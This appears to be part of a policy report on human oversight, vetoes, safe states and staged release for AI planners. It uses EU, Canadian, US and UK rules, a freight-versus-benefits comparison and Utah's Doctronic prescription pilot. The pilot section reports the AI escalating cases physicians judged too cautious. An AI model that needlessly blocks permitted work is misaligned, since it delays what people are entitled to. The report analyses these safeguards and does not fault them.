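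Suppose a planner can delay a payment by a week or end a disability pension. The delay might be Level II, but ending the pension could make someone lose their home and would probably be Level III or IV. The agency could have officials make every decision, or it could install a hard veto that blocks the planner from ending any pension and ask for a Level II assessment of the planner's remaining actions. The evidence for Level II would then depend on the veto covering every way a pension can end, including an automatic stop triggered by a change of address.

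The questionnaire also awards points for measures that reduce risk, such as consulting experts and documenting data quality. An agency that earns at least 80% of those points gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. This reduction is a weakness in the scoring, because good documentation makes errors less likely but no easier for the claimant to reverse. For example, a system with a raw score of 55% would drop from Level III, which begins just above 50%, to Level II, where it could refuse claims with no person involved.

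Canada's directive doesn't set a maximum failure rate either. It also excludes national security systems.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It exempts AI that only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as sorting incoming documents. But the exemption never applies to AI in these categories that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or financial situation. A tool that scores claimants for fraud would probably stay high-risk even if an official looked at every score. This closes much of the gap that "principal basis" leaves open in the United States.

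Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output, and stop it in a safe state. Like OMB's guidance, the Act doesn't specify who must be safe when the system stops.

Article 26 covers the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to create a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months, though appeals on some claims take longer than that.

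Article 27 requires most public bodies, and some private ones such as lenders that score creditworthiness, to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment identifies who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer then notifies the national market surveillance authority. No outside reviewer has to approve the assessment first, so, like OMB's impact assessment, it relies heavily on the honesty of the organisation doing it.

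The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number. However, the supplier must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and the agency can test that figure against its own claims.

None of these duties on high-risk AI applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for benefit decisions and similar uses, but an amending law that entered into force in late July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, the date is now 2 August 2028.

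Until then, people in the EU rely mainly on data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A court could therefore treat a planner's output as the decision if officials at a benefits agency nearly always follow it.

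### Defence

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may do this by deciding where a weapon can operate, for how long and against what, without a person having to approve every shot.

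Senior officials must review most such weapons twice, before formal development and before use in the field. Developers must verify and validate the hardware and software, and test the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. After software changes, testers must check that the safety features still work. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews if there is an urgent military need.

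Some weapons don't need the senior reviews, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. A false veto on one of these systems can be as deadly as a missed one, because blocking the shot may let a missile through. Human supervision is also difficult because these attacks happen so fast. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado for an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

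In April 2025, OMB still cited the directive as a policy for high-risk national security uses. A presidential memo in June 2026 then pushed national security agencies to adopt AI faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Anyone preparing evidence under the 2023 procedure should first check that the reviews haven't changed.

The British Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, applies to AI throughout defence, from logistics planners to weapons. Part 1, published in November 2024, sets the mandatory requirements. Teams have to plan verification and validation early, collect evidence throughout the system's life, and assess ethical risks. More serious ethical risks need approval from more senior people. Each defence organisation also names a senior officer responsible for AI. A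 planner that schedules spare parts would need far less evidence than one that recommends targets.

Neither document sets a maximum rate of unintended attacks, so each programme has to set its own limit in the weapon's requirements. Tests can show that the weapon meets this limit only for the tactics and conditions they included, and an enemy has a strong incentive to look for ones that were not tested.

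## The same planner in a freight company and a benefits agency

Suppose a freight company and a benefits agency rent the same AI planner. The company uses it to reassign deliveries between drivers and move customers' orders to different days. The agency uses it to release benefit payments, put payments on hold and recover overpayments. As in the supplier-payments example, the planner proposes 2,000 actions a day, 2 of them harmful, and the veto stops about 22 of them, including 20 by mistake. The two organisations and their thresholds are fictional.

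### Two assurance cases

The safety-case pattern from Hawkins and colleagues suits both operators. It includes a top claim, a list of hazardous scenarios and a *safe operating concept*, which is the set of limits on the system's behaviour that keeps those scenarios under control. For this planner, most of those limits are the vetoes and the safe state.

| | Freight company | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
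| Top claim | The planner and veto are acceptable for rescheduling up to 60 vehicles from this depot, with no medicines or dangerous goods | The planner and veto are acceptable for paying this benefit in one region, and no group of claimants suffers many more errors than the rest |
| Harmful actions | Overworking a driver; overloading a van; sending goods to a thief's address | Paying a fraudster; underpaying or stopping an eligible claimant; demanding money that nobody owes |
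| Safe state | The last approved schedule stands and goods stay at the depot | The claimant keeps receiving the last verified amount and no recovery starts |
| Hard vetoes | Limits on driving hours and vehicle weight; a list of banned goods | No recovery based on averaged income or during an appeal; at most 40 holds a day |
| Soft vetoes | A dispatcher approves changes of address and any change costing over £500 | An official approves every hold and recovery, every first payment and every change of bank account |
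| Who accepts the risk | The director responsible for drivers' safety | A named senior official with no savings target |

The limit on driving hours requires almost no evidence about the planner. Engineers have to submit a ten-hour schedule, which exceeds the limit, through every channel into the dispatch system, including any app that drivers use to swap jobs, and check that it is rejected each time. They also have to show that the recorded hours are right. If they compare 300 shifts with the vans' own driving records and never find the company's figure too low, they can conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that such errors affect no more than about 1% of shifts.

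The company also needs evidence that its safe state is safe. Suppose a schedule with eight and a half hours of driving passes the veto, and a closed road then adds an hour. Blocking every change would leave the driver on a schedule that now breaks the nine-hour limit. The company has to show that drivers will stop when their hours run out, and that someone can fetch the van.

The agency's assurance case has more claims to support. Its lawyers must confirm that the law allows each type of decision on the evidence the planner uses. Officials ignored legal advice about Robodebt, so the assurance case should also name the person who has to act on such advice. Someone outside the payments team then takes separate random samples of releases, holds and recoveries and decides each case again. Testers also ring the helpline posing as claimants whose payments have stopped, give valid proof of eligibility,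 and measure how long the payments take to restart.

Hawkins and colleagues mark the points in a safety case where readers need separate grounds for confidence, and one such point is the list of hazards. The agency's list will probably be incomplete if only its staff write it. An engineer may not know that a payment arriving on Tuesday instead of Monday can come too late for the rent and trigger a bank charge. Habli and colleagues want the people affected by a system, or their representatives, to understand and accept the trade-offs in its safety case. A welfare advice charity could help with both the list and the trade-offs.

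### What a false veto costs

While someone checks a vetoed proposal, the claimant keeps the money if the planner had proposed a hold or a recovery, but gets nothing if it had proposed releasing a payment.

Suppose all 20 false vetoes a day fall on releases, and the agency takes 10 days to resolve each one. The number of people waiting at any time is then

20 × 10 = 200.

If the 10 days are working days and the planner runs at weekends, each case takes 14 days and 280 people are waiting. At £400 a payment, the agency owes the 200 people £80,000. Ten days' interest on one £400 payment, at 5% a year, is only about 55 pence, but a claimant without savings could miss the rent.

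The agency also has to review the two correct vetoes, because staff can't tell in advance which they are. At 30 minutes each, 22 vetoes take 11 hours of staff time a day. An official who can spend six hours a day on reviews gets through 12. With one official, the backlog grows by 10 each working day and reaches 200 in four weeks. Two officials are enough for an average day, but they would clear a backlog slowly. They can review 24 vetoes a day, only two more than come in, so clearing 200 would take them 100 working days. Three officials would take about 14.

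More staff won't shorten the wait much if most of it is spent waiting for a claimant to find a payslip. It would help more to keep paying the last verified amount during the review. The same 200 cases would be under review, but few of those people would be short of money. The agency would risk paying £800 a day on the two harmful proposals, but would avoid delaying £8,000 a day owed to claimants.

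Repeating the previous payment doesn't work for every claimant. A new claimant has no previous amount, so an official should decide those cases first. If a claimant has reported a new bank account, someone has to ring them that day, because the old account may be closed and the new one may belong to a fraudster.

At the freight company, a false veto usually leaves a parcel on its old schedule. If each false veto costs £5 in refunds, 20 a day cost £100. Eleven hours of reviews at £20 an hour would cost £220, so the company saves money by letting the planner propose something else. It should still review one or two vetoes a day to check whether a rule has gone wrong. This calculation doesn't hold for medicines, so the company's top claim excludes them.

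### Releasing the planner in stages

Both operators can start with little at risk and give the planner more freedom as evidence accumulates. The table gives possible conditions for the agency.

| Stage | Start when | Stop or go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on stored cases | Staff have agreed the list of harmful actions and found or written examples of each | A hard veto passes an action it should block |
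| Shadow operation | The hard vetoes have blocked every planted case on every route | Live data differ from the stored data in a way that affects decisions |
| People approve every proposal | No harmful action has got past the veto in 3,000 reviewed proposals | Reviewers miss over 10% of planted cases, or fall two days behind |
| A narrow range of reversible actions | Reviewers have corrected fewer than 1 in 100 proposals of this type over a full payment cycle | One claimant suffers serious harm, or officials reverse more than five actions in a week |
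| Wider use | Two more cycles have stayed within those limits, and staff have rehearsed working without the planner | Any group's error rate reaches twice the average |

Only about three of the three thousand proposals would be harmful, so a veto that missed half of all harmful actions would still have roughly a one in five chance of passing. The planted cases therefore have to supply most of the evidence about the veto, and the shadow period mainly tests the planner and its data.

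The planner produces 3,000 proposals in two days, so each stage also needs a minimum duration. A two-day stage in May would not cover the week before Christmas at a depot, or the month when benefit rates change.

When people approve every proposal, the planner has to work on a small scale. Reviewing 100 proposals a day from one local office takes three hours and twenty minutes at two minutes each. The freight company might then let the planner reorder one driver's stops without approval before the van leaves. The agency might let it release a payment without approval only if the amount and the bank account are unchanged. Officials could permanently keep deciding whether to hold or recover payments, even after the planner is widely used.

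An organization can stop the planner only if it still has people who can do the work. If an official takes five minutes to handle a case by hand, 2,000 cases a day require about 28 officials. An agency that has already cut those jobs can't stop the planner without stopping the payments.

*Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), which the Urban Institute wrote for state and local agencies, advises small teams that cannot meet every goal to concentrate on what matters most for their agent's risks, record what they have left out, and plan to close the gaps later. That is reasonable for an agent that explains a benefits form. But if the missing evidence concerns stopped payments, the agency should not let the planner stop any payments until it has that evidence.

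### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, the US state of Utah has been running a staged release of an AI system, built by Doctronic, that renews prescriptions. The state has suspended the rules that would have prevented it. Patients prove their identity and photograph an old prescription label. The system looks for a newer prescription, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and then recommends a renewal of up to 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not change a dose, renew a controlled drug or go beyond a list of about 190 medicines.

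The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though it is titled a draft. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after the pharmacy receives it, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks.

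Spread across about 190 medicines, 250 patients average little more than one per medicine. The state later changed this condition, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval before it can advance. If the groups follow the classes in the agreement's list, good results with blood-pressure tablets no longer count towards advancing blood thinners. The state also removed two drugs from the list.

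Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician. Physicians judged 31% of the clinical escalations too cautious.

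Of every 1,000 requests, 720 would be recommended for renewal and 280 escalated. The first physician would question about 65 of the recommended renewals, and about 22 would satisfy neither physician. Up to 87 of the escalations would be false vetoes. These probably did little harm in most cases, since a physician could still renew the prescription, but a patient who runs out of an antidepressant while waiting is worse off.

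Doctronic's own physicians reviewed a small sample of renewals, using the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, both physicians could wrongly agree with it. The American College of Physicians has a related concern, because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse. Utah has since started an independent review.

About three months in, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had reported some disagreements by then but rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate attack, and the state didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

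In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the signing. The state refused the next day, pointing out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. Officials were right that the first phase carried little extra risk, but the board would have been more useful before the signing, when it could have asked for pass marks. The board now has a working group that meets the AI office regularly.

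In August, after seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase. A slow start is reasonable for a staged release because the office's policy is to advance pilots based on evidence rather than a schedule.

Utah's newer pilots have stricter conditions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three that the state announced in October, including one that will prescribe acne treatments. For AI prescribing of new treatments, the office requires two physicians to approve every prescription at first. The company can apply to advance only after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops. A hard stop is a case the AI must refuse or hand over, such as a pregnant patient. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to human review.

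These are real thresholds, but the condition on hard stops may be weaker than it looks. If only 20 of 300 patients have a condition that should trigger a hard stop, a perfect record on those 20 shows with 95% confidence only that the system misses fewer than about 14% of such cases. The company could lower that bound by adding planted cases. August AI, another of the new pilots, will begin with lower-risk drugs from a list of about 148, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

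A benefits agency could adopt several of these conditions, such as publishing its pass marks, releasing each type of payment separately, and returning automatically to full human review after one serious harm. Utah also requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state, a rule that would suit claimants too.

### Retesting after a change

Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would reduce false vetoes, but the earlier agreement rate would no longer describe the system in use. Reviewers would need to check a new set of renewals, particularly those the old settings would have escalated.

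A new model requires repeating the offline tests and shadow operation, but an unchanged hard veto doesn't need new proofs. Because the company and the agency rent the same planner, one update reaches both. The company might need a few days of shadow operation before it switches to the new version. The agency should also have people approve proposals again until the new version has completed a payment cycle.

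A change to the rules can cause wrong decisions even when every program works. Suppose the government raises the earnings limit for a benefit, and the agency updates the planner but not the veto. If 3% of 100,000 claimants earn between the old limit and the new one, the veto wrongly stops 3,000 payments in one cycle, and reviewing them takes 1,500 hours. To prevent this, staff can run last month's cases under both the old and new rules and list every decision that differs. Each decision on the list should involve someone the change was meant to affect.

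New *data* require checking the veto's inputs against an independent source. A freight company might install a tracking system that records loading time separately from driving time. If the veto reads only the driving figure, a driver who spent an hour loading appears to have an extra hour left. Running the old and new tracking systems side by side for a week would show the difference.

A change in the *population* is the easiest to overlook, because nobody has installed anything. The company may start using temporary drivers, some of whom have already driven all morning for another firm. The veto correctly adds up the hours in the company's own accurate records, but the total is too low because it leaves out the hours driven for the other firm. The agency may extend the planner to a region where more people have several part-time jobs. Every few months, each operator should compare its current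 drivers or claimants with the people in its test data, and it should test any new group before relying on earlier results.

### Business and government risk

The table compares the two cases with a private power company whose planner decides which areas to disconnect when supply is short and a government office whose planner books meeting rooms.

| | Freight company | Benefits agency | Power company | Room booking |
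|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Usually good; the parcel goes tomorrow | Money can be repaid, but a lost home may not be recovered | Power returns within hours, but an injury may be permanent | Complete |
| Discovery | Hours, from customers | Claimants know within days; the agency may take years | Minutes | When two groups arrive |
| Who bears the loss | Mostly the company; drivers and other road users if hours are wrong | Claimants or taxpayers | Everyone in the area | Staff, for a few minutes |
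| Exit | Customers can change carrier | None | None, with a single local network | Another room |
| Appeal | A complaint or a civil claim | A legal right, which many people don't use | A complaint, which can't restore power in time | A word with the organiser |
| Disclosure | Whatever contracts require | Reasons to each claimant, and often public records | Reports to a regulator after serious failures | Hardly any needed |

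On most rows, the private power company resembles the benefits agency more than the freight company. Suppose its planner wrongly disconnects 10,000 homes for two hours, and one in 500 of those homes has someone who depends on medical equipment. Twenty people then rely on batteries. The company discovers the mistake at once, but that doesn't help much if the batteries last an hour. The company needs a hard veto on disconnecting certain addresses, strong evidence that its list of those addresses is current, and a rehearsed way to restore power.

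A private hospital that lets a planner postpone operations is in a similar position to the benefits agency. A patient may not know that a three-week delay was a mistake, and may be too ill to look for another hospital. An independent clinician should check a sample of postponed operations, just as the agency has someone check a sample of stopped payments.

A week's trial and a phone number for complaints would be enough for the meeting-room planner, even though it belongs to the government. The agency has extra duties because it decides what people are legally entitled to, so those duties don't apply to allocating rooms and equipment. But a private firm that decides benefit claims under contract needs nearly all the evidence that the agency would.

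Even a room booking can matter if the room is used for appeal hearings, because a double booking could postpone a claimant's hearing by weeks while their payments remain stopped. The office can keep its simple trial if it excludes that room from the planner's operating envelope and has a clerk book it.
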